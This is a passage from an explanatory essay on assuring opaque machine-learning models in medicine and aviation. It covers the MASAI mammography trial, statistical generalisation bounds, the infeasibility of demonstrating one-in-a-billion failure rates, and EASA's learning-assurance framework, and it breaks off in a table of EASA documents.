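Both networks' Grad-CAM maps had passed the weight-randomisation test. But adding heatmap concentration to an error detector based on the network's confidence never raised the detector's AUC by more than about 0.01, and for this network in Hanoi it made the detector worse. Heatmap concentration is a crude measure, and a radiologist studying the maps might notice things it misses. Still, these results support the warning about false reassurance, because a map in the right place was little help in judging whether the output was right. Harvard Catalyst reports that some clinics already use such maps for quality assurance.

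### The MASAI trial

London's alternative requires evidence from patients that an opaque system can work. The strongest example is the Swedish trial of Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence (MASAI). *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* identifies the trial's software as Transpara, a convolutional neural network, the same broad type of model as the chest X-ray networks.

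Two radiologists normally read each mammogram in European screening programmes. Between April 2021 and December 2022, the MASAI researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to this standard reading or to reading with AI support. In the AI group, the software gave each examination a risk score. One radiologist read the lower-risk examinations and two read the high-risk ones, with suspicious areas marked on the images. According to *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening*, about 90 per cent of examinations went to a single reader.

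The main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between a clear screening result and the next screening round. These are often more aggressive than cancers found at screening. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) reports the final rates, and *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (ecancer, 2026) adds the raw counts.

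| | AI-supported reading | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Sensitivity (share of all these cancers found at screening) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity (share of women without cancer given a clear result) | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The trial was designed to show that AI support was not appreciably worse, meaning that the interval-cancer rate was no more than 20 per cent higher. The observed rate was 12 per cent lower, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 35 per cent lower to 18 per cent higher, so AI support met the target. The trial did not establish that AI support reduces interval cancers, although ecancer presents the 12 per cent as a reduction.

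The evidence that AI helps find more cancers at screening is firmer. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* reports detection rates of 6.4 per 1,000 women with AI and 5.0 without it, an increase of 29 per cent (confidence interval 9 to 51 per cent). Radiologists' reading workload fell by 44 per cent.

AI-supported reading found 76 more cancers at screening, but only 11 fewer appeared in the following two years. Some of the remaining extra cancers would probably have surfaced later, and finding them early may have helped. Others might never have harmed the woman, which screening specialists call over-detection, but detecting them still raises measured sensitivity. The published outcomes do not include deaths from breast cancer, so the trial does not yet show how much the extra detections help.

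A German study of 463,094 women also found more cancers with AI, 6.7 per 1,000 compared with 5.7 without it, though it did not assign women at random. MASAI used one AI system and one type of mammography machine in one country, with moderately to highly experienced radiologists. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reports that many Swedish regions have started to introduce the method.

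MASAI supports London's main claim because it produced good evidence for an opaque system without anyone first explaining how the network reads a mammogram. But in the trial, at least one radiologist also read each examination, and the software marked the images. The trial did not compare reading with and without an explanation, and Gommers says the results do not support replacing radiologists.

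### What explanations can add to a trial

Defenders of explainable AI reply that overall accuracy doesn't answer every question about a model. Grote, a philosopher at the University of Tübingen, argues that opacity is a problem when it makes it harder to ensure that a model generalises or that doctors and software make good decisions together. He prefers models designed to be interpretable over both after-the-fact explanations and reliance on results alone. A review of the debate, *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability*, finds a compelling case against opaque systems that act autonomously, but not against every medical system that lacks explanations. The case against autonomous systems doesn't apply to MASAI, because a radiologist reads every examination.

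Some people need an explanation of a single case, which a trial result cannot provide. A patient may want to challenge a recommendation, and an accident investigator has to work out what went wrong in a particular accident. McDermid and colleagues consider these legitimate uses for explanations, but add that explanation methods describe a prediction without justifying it. If a model gives great weight to a patient's age, the justification has to come from the people who chose the data and decided how to train the model.

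Jia and colleagues, from the same group at the University of York and a hospital in Bradford, give explanations a specific role in a safety case, the structured argument that a system is safe enough for its intended use. Their example is software that advises when to take a patient off a ventilator. As with the runway camera, nobody can write a complete specification for that decision. But doctors can use explanations to check whether the predictions rest on valid clinical factors and fit medical knowledge. If the attribution scores showed that the model relied heavily on which ward a patient was in, the team could investigate before using it, even if it had scored well on past records.

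They list explainability as one of six aspects of safety, alongside performance, data management, robustness, the human–machine interface and other safety controls. They conclude that explanations are valuable evidence but cannot assure safety by themselves. This is compatible with Ghassemi's view, since she too would use explanations to audit systems.

The York approach still depends on how faithful the explanations are. If an explanation points to a possible problem, it is useful even when the method is imperfect, because developers can check the problem directly, for example by removing the ward from the data and retraining. Finding no problem is much weaker evidence, since the method may have missed one. A safety case that cites explanations as evidence that a model is sound should therefore also include tests of the explanation method.

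### How far the comparison with drugs holds

Breast screening suits London's comparison well. Cancer is common enough for a trial of about 106,000 women to include 775 cases, and most of the relevant outcomes appear within two years. Researchers can compare the software with standard double reading and check safety during the trial, as the MASAI team did after the first 80,033 women. *Augmentation or erosion?* gives the detection rates at that point as 6.1 per 1,000 with AI and 5.1 without.

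Even in medicine, a hospital may learn less from a trial of a model than from a trial of a drug. Patients differ from place to place in both cases, but a tablet contains the same substance everywhere, while a model's input changes with the scanner and how staff use it. One of Chapagai and colleagues' networks flagged 42.4 per cent of patients with fluid in the lungs (oedema) at the NIH but only 0.8 per cent at Stanford. It still ranked patients fairly well at Stanford, with an AUC above 0.82, but the threshold set at the NIH no longer worked. London's rule that approval should cover only validated uses would also have to restrict approval to the equipment and settings in which a model was tested.

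This comparison does not work for flight control. A trial the size of MASAI would be far too small to measure a failure rate of one in a billion flight hours, and no airline could randomly assign passengers to a controller whose safety was still in doubt. A controller that fails during landing can also kill everyone on board at once, whereas a later examination may still find a cancer that a radiologist missed.

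The two fields also count errors differently. MASAI was a success even though 82 women in the AI group developed interval cancers, because standard reading did no better. Aviation sets a separate limit for each catastrophic failure, so smoother braking on other landings cannot make up for a controller that sometimes locks the wheels.

London's reasoning does not extend to this case either. He rejects the demand for explanations in fields such as medicine, where knowledge of causes is poor, and contrasts them with structural engineering, where it is good. Flight control is closer to structural engineering, because engineers can calculate how an aircraft will respond when a control surface moves. The runway camera is harder to place because it resembles both medicine and flight control. Nobody can write down what makes a set of pixels a vehicle, but a missed vehicle could cause a disaster,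 and it would be unethical to run a trial that waited for one to happen.

Some medical devices raise the same difficulty. Researchers can learn a lot about an automated insulin pump's usual performance from a randomized trial, because each patient provides glucose readings all day. But the trial could still be too small to include the rare combination of a faulty sensor and a sleeping patient that leads to a fatal overdose.

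## What theory and testing cannot guarantee about a learned model

A trial may be too small to include a rare overdose and, more generally, even excellent test results support only a modest claim about how often a learned model will fail later. Sceptics conclude that no evidence available today justifies using a learned component in the most critical roles, where one failure could kill everyone on an aircraft. They argue that engineers cannot specify precisely enough what such a component must do, and that statistical guarantees are far too weak to compensate.

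### The missing specification

Alwyn Goodloe, of NASA's Langley Research Center, calls a specification actionable if it is precise enough to settle what counts as wrong, as the brake rule is. Without one, testers of the runway camera have no general way to decide the right answer for a new input. They can compare the camera's output with the label on a photograph, but any claim about unlabelled scenes is at best statistical. Formal proof also requires such a specification, because engineers need a property to prove. Goodloe thinks this is why so many researchers verify the same property, that tiny changes to an image do not change the label a model gives it.

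He doubts that explanations would fill the gap, because explanations that help accident investigators and developers do not clearly improve assurance before the flight. He also does not think that current explanations serve users well. Passengers in a self-driving car that suddenly leaves the motorway would like to know whether it is avoiding an accident ahead or malfunctioning, but the explanations are too technical for them.

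Goodloe undervalues the audits that Jia and colleagues describe, because finding that a model relies on the wrong input is evidence about its safety. But without a specification, nobody can tell when such an audit has found everything that matters.

Other engineers propose licensing a learned component that replaces a human, much as regulators license pilots. Goodloe replies that the exam is only part of licensing a pilot. Licensing rules often also set a minimum age and require an apprenticeship, during which mentors remove candidates who cannot cope with chaotic situations. Nobody understands what people gain from that experience well enough to test a network for it.

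Goodloe would therefore use machine learning only where an actionable specification exists, either for the component itself or for other parts of the system that can keep it safe. One candidate is the collision-avoidance system ACAS Xu. For perception, he hopes that mathematicians can extract specifications from the data. Using a method called persistent homology, they treat each image as a point in space and join nearby points, gradually increasing the distance at which points are joined. Clusters and holes that persist over a wide range of distances probably reflect real structure, while short-lived ones are noise. He describes this as basic research. If the collected images have gaps, the specification could have them too.

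Part of the problem comes from the task rather than from machine learning. Rueß and Burton (2022), in *Safe AI*, separate the difficulty of working in an open environment, which nobody can fully describe, from the difficulties that a particular learning technique adds. A hand-written vehicle detector would also lack a complete specification, and it would probably perform too poorly for anyone to propose installing it.

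### What a test set can show

Suppose engineers test the frozen runway camera on n labelled images it has never processed. Its observed error R̂ is the share it gets wrong. Its true error R is the share it would get wrong in use, with each kind of image weighted by how often it occurs. Bensalem, Cheng and colleagues (2023) point out in *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems* that R is the same quantity as the probability of failure on demand in IEC 61508, a general safety standard for electronic systems.

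A result called Hoeffding's inequality limits how misleading the test can be. The chance that R exceeds R̂ by more than ε is at most e^(−2nε²). Setting this chance equal to δ and solving for ε gives

R ≤ R̂ + √(ln(1/δ) / 2n),

which holds with probability at least 1 − δ. With 10,000 images and δ = 0.05, ln(1/δ) is about 3, so the margin is √(3/20,000) = 0.012, or 1.2 percentage points. If the camera gets 1 per cent of the test images wrong, engineers can be 95 per cent confident that its true error is no more than 2.2 per cent.

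The formula does not include the number of weights, so the guarantee is as good for an opaque network as for a five-item risk score. When the model makes no errors, a more exact calculation gives a limit of about 3/n.

| Test images | Margin above observed error | Limit on true error after a perfect score |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 3.9 points | 3 in 1,000 |
| 10,000 | 1.2 points | 3 in 10,000 |
| 1 million | 0.12 points | 3 in 1 million |
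| 1 billion | 0.004 points | 3 in 1 billion |

The guarantee holds only if the test images are independent of one another, they come from the same distribution as the images the model receives in use, and engineers fixed the model before looking at the results. Testing several models on the same images can invalidate the guarantee unless engineers control it carefully, according to *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II* (Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues, 2024), a joint report by the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) and the Swiss company Daedalean. If engineers test 100 networks and keep the best, they must replace ln(1/δ) with ln(100/δ), and the margin for 10,000 images grows from 1.2 to 1.9 percentage points.

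Independence is hard to achieve with video. Pai (2025), in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, analyses a camera system that warns pilots when their taxiing aircraft approaches a "No Entry" sign. The pilots are supposed to see the sign anyway, so a missed warning is only a minor failure, and the system may miss no more than 2 signs in 10,000. It examines 12 images on each approach and reports a sign if the network detects one in at least 6. If the network misses the sign in a tenth of images, independently each time, the chance of 7 or more misses is

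Σ (from i = 7 to 12) C(12, i) × 0.1ⁱ × 0.9¹²⁻ⁱ ≈ 0.00005,

where C(12, i) is the number of ways to choose i images out of 12. This is comfortably within the limit. Pai finds that the network could miss up to about 12.4 per cent of images before the system exceeded it. To measure the miss rate to within 1.2 points, with at most a 1 in 1,000 chance of being further out, engineers would need 26,393 independent images.

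But if snow covers a sign in one image, it will cover the sign in the next. In the extreme case, the network detects a given sign in all 12 images or in none, so a 10 per cent miss rate per image means the system misses one sign in ten. Pai acknowledges that consecutive images are not independent. He assumes independence only to set the requirements, and says that engineers must check them on realistic sequences. To show directly that the system misses fewer than 2 signs in 10,000, they would need about 15,000 separate approaches without a miss. Testing on that scale is possible for a failure with minor effects.

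### Bounds based on complexity

A developer with few labelled images may want to train on all of them and calculate a guarantee from the training error. *Certification of embedded systems based on Machine Learning* (Vidot, Gabreau and colleagues, 2021) gives the general form of such guarantees, called probably approximately correct (PAC) bounds. With probability at least 1 − δ, the gap between the true error and the training error is at most a margin that depends on the training set's size, δ and the model's complexity.

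The simplest version extends the correction for trying 100 networks. During training, the optimiser in effect chooses from every network that the architecture allows. If there are N of them, the margin becomes

√((ln N + ln(1/δ)) / 2n).

The pneumonia network that Zech and colleagues trained had almost seven million weights. If a computer stores each weight in 32 bits, the number of different networks the architecture allows, N, is about 2^224,000,000, and ln N is about 155 million. Even if all 158,323 X-rays in their study had gone into training, the margin would be about 22, or 2,200 percentage points. Engineers call such a bound vacuous, because no network can be wrong more than 100 per cent of the time. Training on 78 million X-rays would reduce the margin only to 100 percentage points.

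Theorists have better measures of complexity than counting networks, but these can also give useless bounds for large networks, even when the network the developer trained works well. This is because a bound that covers every network an architecture allows must also cover one that has only memorised its training set, like the network that Adebayo and colleagues trained on shuffled labels.

PAC-Bayes bounds improve on this by taking account of where training ended up. Before training, the developer chooses a probability distribution P over possible networks. Training produces a second distribution, Q, concentrated on networks that fit the data. One common form of the bound is

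R(Q) ≤ R̂(Q) + √((KL(Q‖P) + ln(2√n/δ)) / 2n),

where R(Q) and R̂(Q) are the average true and training errors of networks drawn from Q. The term KL(Q‖P), the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far Q has moved from P. If it were 5,000 for the pneumonia network (an invented figure), the margin would be 12.6 percentage points instead of 2,200. In 2017 Dziugaite and Roy used this approach to calculate non-vacuous bounds for networks with many more parameters than training examples.

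A PAC-Bayes bound of this kind applies to the average error of networks drawn at random from Q. An aircraft would carry one frozen network, so extending the bound to that network takes further work. The developer must also choose P without using the examples that enter the bound. Setting some data aside to choose a good P can make the bound much tighter, but the developer could instead have used that data as an ordinary test set.

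Theorists are still trying to reduce the complexity term. *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds* (2025) examines whether rescaling the weights can help. In a network whose nodes turn negative values into zero, doubling the weights into a node and halving the weights out of it leaves every output unchanged, but it can change the KL term. A bound may therefore be loose because of differences in the weights that do not affect the network's outputs. *Dimension-Free PAC-Bayes Generalization for Deep Neural Networks via Dirichlet Processes* (2026) pursues bounds that do not depend on the number of parameters, and *Escaping Parameter Space* (2026) bases its bounds on the quality of a network's learned representation. The latter also cites a 2025 position paper titled *Many generalization measures for deep learning are fragile*.

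*Bound to Disagree* (2026) uses certifiable surrogates, which are substitute models whose error is easier to bound. A network can be wrong only where its surrogate is wrong or where the two disagree, so its error rate is at most the surrogate's error rate plus the rate of disagreement. Engineers can measure disagreement on unlabelled images, which are much cheaper than labelled ones.

Such work may help explain why large networks generalise at all, and it could be useful where labelled data are scarce, but it cannot remove the need for data. Even if the KL term in the bound above fell to zero, the remaining margin would be slightly larger than the margin from a fresh test set of the same size.

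### Conformal prediction

Another method, conformal prediction, returns a set of possible answers that will usually include the right one. Engineers set aside some labelled images, say 999, and score how badly the network did on each, for example as one minus the probability it gave to the correct label. They take the 950th smallest score as a threshold. For a new image, the software lists every label whose score would not exceed the threshold.

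If the new image comes from the same source as the 999, the score of its correct label is equally likely to fall at any of the 1,000 possible ranks. It therefore has a 95 per cent chance of being among the lowest 950, in which case the list includes the correct label. In general,

P(correct label is in the list) ≥ 1 − α,

where α is the error rate that the engineers choose. The result holds for any model, however opaque, and needs no measure of complexity. Pai notes that Scheerer and colleagues have used conformal prediction to calculate lower limits on a network's reliability.

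The 95 per cent is an average over all images. Suppose nine-tenths of the runway images were taken in daytime, and the list includes the correct label for all of these but for only half the night images. The average is still 95 per cent. Engineers can calibrate separately for day and night to get a guarantee for each, but they must identify the right groups in advance and collect enough labelled images of every group. Without further assumptions, no such method can guarantee 95 per cent for each individual image unless its lists are too long to be useful.

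A list may also contain both "vehicle" and "clear". A radiologist can look again when a result is ambiguous, but an automatic braking system must still decide whether to brake. To guarantee an error rate of one in a billion, engineers would need about a billion calibration images. With fewer, the only list that satisfies the guarantee contains every label.

### Three billion hours without a failure

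Aviation's strictest failure target runs into the same arithmetic. If a system fails at a constant rate λ per hour, the chance that it runs for t hours without failing is e^(−λt). To claim with 95 per cent confidence that λ is below 10⁻⁹, engineers must run it for so long that a system with λ = 10⁻⁹ would have had only a 5 per cent chance of surviving. This gives

t = ln(20) / 10⁻⁹ ≈ 3 × 10⁹ hours,

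or about 340,000 years. A thousand aircraft flying day and night would need more than three centuries, and a single failure would mean starting again or testing for longer.

Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, made this argument about conventional programs. They calculated that if a system has a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a 10-hour flight, testers running a single copy would wait an average of 1.14 million years to observe one failure. With 10,000 copies, the average wait would be 114 years. Their reasoning applies equally to a frozen network, since its failures, like those of a conventional program, look random only because nobody knows which inputs will come next.

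In the same year, Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reached a similar conclusion by asking how much a long run without failures should change someone's beliefs. For an observer with no earlier knowledge of the system, the chance of surviving another t hours after t₀ hours without failure is

t₀ / (t₀ + t).

After 1,000 hours without failure, the chance of another 1,000 is therefore 50 per cent. To be as confident about the next billion hours, an observer would first need a billion hours without failure. The observer could reach a stronger conclusion sooner only by starting with strong evidence from another source.

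The target of 10⁻⁹ failures per hour is reasonable. Littlewood and Strigini calculate that at this rate a fleet of 1,000 aircraft has about a 10 per cent chance of at least one such failure in 30 years, and each aircraft has many critical systems.

Finding and fixing faults does not shorten the test enough. Butler and Finelli fitted a standard model of debugging to data from several programs and found that exposing the last fault that mattered would take tens or hundreds of thousands of years. Each repair may also introduce a new fault. This problem is worse for a network because retraining can change every weight, which makes the old version's safe flight hours weak evidence about the new version.

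Simulation can produce far more test hours than flying. In their retrospective *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) agree that faster computers have made very long tests feasible, but point out that the test equipment then becomes a source of doubt. For the runway camera, engineers would have to show that billions of artificial scenes resemble real ones closely enough, including rare scenes nobody has photographed.

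Less demanding targets require less testing. To show that a scan reader makes a particular serious error in fewer than 1 in 10,000 cases, a developer must test it on about 30,000 suitable scans without seeing that error. This is expensive, but hospitals have archives of that size.

### When conditions change

All these guarantees assume that the inputs a model receives in use come from the same distribution as the test inputs. Cima and colleagues call this an "essential prerequisite" for guaranteeing performance on unseen data. A simple example with invented figures shows how badly a bound can fail when this assumption is false.

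| | Error rate | Share of test images | Share of images in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day | 0.5% | 99% | 50% |
| Night | 20% | 1% | 50% |
| Overall error | | 0.7% | 10.3% |

If the test contained 10,000 images, the bound would limit the true error to 1.9 per cent. An airline that made half its landings at night would see an error rate more than five times that limit, even though the network was unchanged and the calculation was correct.

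Engineers can correct for a shift if they know exactly how the conditions differ. Without a detailed description, they can use the inequality

error in use ≤ error in testing + d,

where d is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to any event. Here d is 0.49, the difference in the share of night images, so the inequality allows an error of almost 50 per cent. And if the conditions change in a way that nobody expected, d is unknown and there is no useful bound at all.

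Conventional software has a version of this problem. Littlewood and Strigini observed that the same operating system can be much more reliable at one site than at another, and that there was no way to predict reliability in one environment from tests in a different one. Engineers can at least read a conventional program and work out what it will do with an unusual input. With a learned model, they mostly have to define its operational design domain, the range of conditions in which it is meant to work, and try to keep it there. Pai adds that a failure probability stays constant only while the input distribution does, so any safety claim needs a period for which it is valid.

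Even a representative test may fail to distinguish a safe model from a dangerous one. Suppose 50 of 10,000 test images show a wet runway at night. Two networks do equally well on the other images, but one gets all 50 right and the other gets all 50 wrong. Their overall scores differ by only half a percentage point, well within the 1.2-point margin, even though the second network fails every time the runway is wet at night.

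Researchers call a training process underspecified when the training data and the test score do not determine which of several very different models the developer will get. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, most of them at Google, drew attention to this problem in 2020 by training groups of networks that were identical except for random choices such as the starting weights. The networks performed almost equally well on ordinary test data but differed on stress tests, such as one using eye photographs from a type of camera not in the training data.

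The same abundance of equally accurate models gives Rudin hope of finding an interpretable one. For safety assessors, it means that a good result from one training run is little evidence of how the next will behave in unusual conditions. Developers can test for the differences they think of, but they can't detect the others from the test score.

Such differences also do not make it safe to let several networks vote, and Redman and colleagues already doubted that it was. Littlewood and Strigini report that programs written by separate teams tended to fail on the same inputs, partly because some inputs are harder than others. Separately trained networks that disagree about one wet runway may still all fail on another.

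### Why conventional software is allowed to fly

One reply is that aviation also trusts a development process for conventional flight software, under guidelines that, according to Pai, deliberately avoid failure probabilities. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* quotes one standard that offers no guidance on predicting reliability from development data, because the available methods "did not provide results in which confidence can be placed". If a disciplined process is enough for a braking program, it seems unfair to demand three billion hours from a network.

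Littlewood and Strigini are an awkward source for either side here. In 2011 they reported that some people had used their own argument to defend the existing rules, since a proof that nobody can provide is not worth demanding. They disagreed, because there was little hard evidence of how well the recommended practices work. A good record helps less than one might think. If a method has succeeded in all n of its previous uses, and an observer knows nothing else about it, the chance that it succeeds next time is

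(n + 1) / (n + 2).

After ten successes out of ten, this calculation still leaves one chance in twelve that the next product falls short. That is cautious, since aviation has far more experience than ten projects and, as Goodloe says, an exemplary safety record. That record is the best argument for trusting the process. But Littlewood and Strigini also point out that past success is evidence only about similar products, and a trained network differs from a hand-written program in almost every step of its development.

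The more serious difference is in what a development process is evidence of. According to Littlewood and Strigini, good practice is evidence that a program may contain no faults at all, rather than evidence for a particular failure rate. If assessors are 99 per cent sure that the brake program is free of faults, its expected failure rate is a hundredth of what a faulty version's would be. They can be that sure because the requirement is short, a reviewer can check each line of code against it, and any fault would be a definite mistake that somebody could find and remove.

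Nobody can reasonably believe that a network that has to interpret images is perfect. Bensalem and colleagues note that failures of learned models are too easy to find for perfection to be plausible in real applications. A network that gets 1 per cent of its test images wrong is known to be imperfect, however carefully its developers worked. They can't argue that it may be perfect, so they need to establish a failure rate, which testing cannot do at the required level.

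Data are also harder to review than requirements. Reviewers can check that each image has the right label, but they can't identify missing images this way. Vidot and colleagues write that developers who use millions of images to describe a runway are betting that the data will complete the requirements.

Learning processes still vary in quality, and European regulators ask developers to include evidence about generalisation in theirs. Such a process could reduce errors considerably, but it would be weaker than the process for the brake program because its reviewers have no complete statement of correct behaviour to compare the learned model with.

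The sceptics' argument is therefore strongest against a perception network that could cause a catastrophe by itself, and much weaker against a learned version of a function that engineers can already specify or a network whose failures have minor effects. For systems that nobody can validate to the required level, Littlewood and Strigini suggest using them while openly acknowledging limited confidence in them, not using them, or setting a less strict target as a public decision about acceptable risk. Pai's sign detector avoids this choice. The pilots remain responsible for seeing the sign, so the network only has to meet a target that engineers could realistically test.

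## The European aviation approach: assuring the learning process

Regulators approve conventional flight software based on a disciplined development process rather than a measured failure rate. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) wants to extend this approach to machine learning. Developers would work toward fixed objectives for collecting data, training a network and checking the result, and EASA would judge whether they had met them.

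EASA's *Concept Paper Issue 2* (2024) defines learning assurance as planned and systematic actions that show, with adequate confidence, that developers have found and corrected the errors in a data-driven learning process. The resulting component must meet its requirements at a stated level of performance. It must also generalise to new inputs and be robust, meaning that noise, small input changes and unusual conditions do not easily disrupt it.

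The new methods apply only to the trained parts of a system. If an aircraft used a neural network to help with braking, the rest of the braking system would still need written requirements, traceable code and coverage tests.

### Which systems EASA will consider

EASA grades each system on two scales. The assurance level, from A to E, depends on how serious a failure would be, as it does for any other component. The AI level depends on how much authority the system has. The table applies EASA's AI levels to the camera used to detect vehicles on the runway.

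| AI level | Who decides and acts | What the runway camera might do |
|---|---|---|
| 1A | Pilots, with extra information from the system | Mark a vehicle on the cockpit display |
| 1B | Pilots, with advice from the system | Advise the pilots to abandon the landing |
| 2A | The system performs tasks agreed in advance, and pilots can override it | Start the climb away from the runway |
| 2B | Pilots and system share a goal and divide the tasks between them as they go | Fly the climb while the pilots talk to the tower, then hand it back |
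| 3A | The system, with a person monitoring remotely | Abandon the landing of an uncrewed aircraft while an operator watches |
| 3B | The system alone | Do the same with no operator |

Issue 2 covers only frozen models at levels 1 and 2. For supervised learning, EASA will not at first accept learned components of aircraft systems at assurance level A or B. For unsupervised learning, in which the training data have no labels, it will at first accept only level D. EASA explains that in-service experience is limited and that developers still lack agreed ways to meet some of the hardest objectives at the highest levels.

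EASA doesn't yet let engineers give a learned component a lower assurance level when an independent backup would cover its failure, although they can often do this for conventional components. A runway camera graded C therefore has to meet the level C objectives even if the aircraft has another way to detect vehicles.

With these limits, EASA concedes much of what the sceptics argue. It does not claim that a good learning process can replace the missing three billion test hours for a component whose failure would be catastrophic.

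### A runway camera in the W-shaped life cycle

Engineers usually draw the development of an aircraft system as a V. They work down the left side from the aircraft's requirements to the detailed design, then up the right side, testing each stage against the matching requirements. For machine learning, EASA adds another V to make a W. In the first V, developers set requirements, collect data, train the model and verify it on an ordinary computer. In the second, they build the model into the aircraft's hardware and software and verify it again.

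Suppose a supplier is developing the runway camera as a level 1A system, and the safety assessment gives it assurance level C. Before collecting any images, the supplier lists the camera's users, their goals and the tasks they are responsible for. It also writes scenarios for using the camera, including some in which the camera fails or performs badly.

The supplier uses these to define the operational domain, the conditions in which the whole system has to work. It might include paved runways by day and night, in rain or light snow, with at least 1,500 metres of visibility. EASA wants developers to record how the conditions depend on one another. For example, the camera may have to detect a van from two kilometres away in clear weather but only one kilometre in rain.

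The network needs a more detailed description, called the operational design domain. "Rain" is enough for an airline deciding when pilots may use the camera, but a network may also respond to drops on the lens, reflections from wet asphalt and the angle of the sun. The operational design domain covers the AI/ML constituent, which is EASA's term for the network and the ordinary software that prepares its images and turns its score into an alert. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) sets out steps for deriving this description from the less detailed one, using collision avoidance as the example.

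The operational design domain then determines which images the supplier needs. Bezzecchi and colleagues list completeness, accuracy and correct labels among the qualities that developers must define and then verify. Covering every combination of conditions quickly becomes expensive. If the domain distinguishes five kinds of weather, four kinds of lighting, six types of vehicle, ten distances and three runway surfaces, there are 3,600 combinations. To show with 95 per cent confidence that the error rate in any one of them is below 1 per cent, the system must process about 300 test images of that combination without a mistake. Testing all 3,600 would take about 1.08 million images. Engineers can merge categories to save money, but they may then miss a weakness in one combination.

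EASA also asks for representative data, and a complete set of images may not be representative. Suppose snow lies on the runway in 1 per cent of landings, and engineers make it half of the test set to have enough examples. If the network gets 5 per cent of snow images wrong and 0.2 per cent of the others, its test error is 2.6 per cent, but its error in use would be about 0.25 per cent. Engineers can correct the average by weighting each condition by how often it occurs. They should still report the 5 per cent separately, because the average understates the error for landings in snow.

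During training, the supplier keeps records that link each version of the network to the raw images, the steps used to prepare them and the training run. If the camera later misses a fuel truck, investigators can check whether the training set contained any. EASA also requires the supplier to identify the computers and software it used for training. These need formal qualification only if the supplier seeks credit for them by arguing that the training process reliably produces a safe model. Bezzecchi and colleagues say the preferred approach is to rely as little as possible on the training environment and concentrate on the finished, frozen model.

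The supplier next tests the network on independent images, using performance measures it has defined for the task. For the camera, these would include the share of vehicles it misses and the rate of false alarms. Robustness tests add noise, blur and other small changes, and try conditions near the edge of the operational design domain. The network fails the test if it detects a van in the original photograph but misses it when the picture is slightly darker.

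The second V begins when the supplier transfers the network to the aircraft's computer, which has less memory and processing power than the machines used for training. Engineers often compress the weights to make them fit, for example by storing each one with fewer digits. Suppose the camera raises an alert whenever the score for "vehicle" is above 0.500. A van that scored 0.503 before compression might score 0.497 afterwards and no longer trigger the alert. The supplier therefore has to document every such change and show that it has not degraded the network's behaviour.

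Ordinary software checks are not enough, because compressing a network's weights can introduce errors even if a programmer implements the compressed weights perfectly. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, after engineers integrate the network into the larger system, they have to compare the installed version with the trained one. If the airline later wants a different processor, the supplier must work out which earlier checks to repeat.

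### Quantified generalisation bounds and the MLEAP project

EASA's objective LM-04 requires developers to quantify generalisation by giving a bound on how much worse the network could do on new inputs than on the data used to develop it. Bezzecchi and colleagues say this typically involves extensive testing on varied data together with theoretical analysis, such as measures of a model's complexity.

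Most of the assurance for the runway camera comes from testing. The 10,000 images provide a margin of 1.2 percentage points, which may be good enough for an advisory system whose failures have minor effects but would be useless for a system that is allowed to fail only once in ten million hours.

EASA warned in Issue 2 that current technology might not yet meet some of its objectives, and it named generalisation bounds as one of the less mature areas for unsupervised learning. It planned to draw the acceptable methods partly from Machine Learning Application Approval (MLEAP), a research project under the EU's Horizon Europe programme.

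EASA (2026) told aviation authorities in Asia and the Pacific that MLEAP had addressed practical methods and tools for generalisation, robustness, and the completeness and representativeness of data. EASA called these topics central to making assurance practicable, but it did not report how tight a bound the project had achieved or for what size of network. The project has also not led the industry to agree on methods for the most critical systems, since the standard the industry is drafting still goes no higher than level C.

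### Explanations for engineers and for pilots

EASA defines explainability as the ability to give people understandable, reliable and relevant information about how a system produces its results. The detail and timing of that information have to suit the person receiving it, so EASA separates explanations for pilots and other operators from those for everyone who works on the system before or after a flight.

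The second group includes developers, certification staff, maintenance engineers and accident investigators. They need details of the model's inner workings to find out which inputs cause which outputs, where the model stops working and whether the data have biased it. For the runway camera, engineers might check whether the network responds to the vehicle itself or to the flashing light on its roof. If it responds to the light, it may miss a car without one that has strayed onto the runway.

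EASA uses the term "operational explainability" for the kind of explanation pilots need. An aircraft on final approach covers about 700 metres in ten seconds, so a pilot has no time to study a chart of feature weights. A box around the vehicle on the display, with its distance from the aircraft, would be more useful. EASA expects such information to help pilots anticipate what the system will do, understand its actions and trust it. In 2026, EASA also warned that people may trust a system too much, and that simply placing a human "in the loop" is not enough.

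Bezzecchi and colleagues mention several techniques that developers can use, including more interpretable model designs, heatmaps, and programs that extract readable rules from a network. Heatmaps call for caution, because in Adebayo and colleagues' experiments some still looked convincing after the network had lost everything it had learned. EASA's definition requires explanations to be reliable, so a developer who submits a heatmap should also have to show that the method used to produce it passes such tests.

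The system must also record data in service so that the developer can monitor its safety and investigators can reconstruct an accident. A recording of the runway image, the network's score and any alert would show whether the network failed to detect the vehicle or the pilots missed the alert, but not necessarily why the network failed.

EASA accepts that developers may not always be able to open the black box far enough to meet every objective. They should still open it as far as practicable, then add safety measures for the remaining risk. For instance, the supplier of the runway camera could restrict it to airports where a ground radar also tracks vehicles, or require the pilots to check the runway themselves. EASA's position is therefore between Rudin's and London's. It does not insist on a model that people can follow in full, but it expects developers to try to understand the model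 even when test results are good.

### From joint studies to proposed rules

EASA developed its approach with the Swiss company Daedalean in studies from 2020 and 2021. Issue 2 later used a Daedalean system that guides landings with a camera as a worked example. Since then, EASA has published guidance and then rule proposals.

| Date | Document | Main addition |
|---|---|---|
| December 2021 | First Concept Paper | Objectives for level 1 systems |
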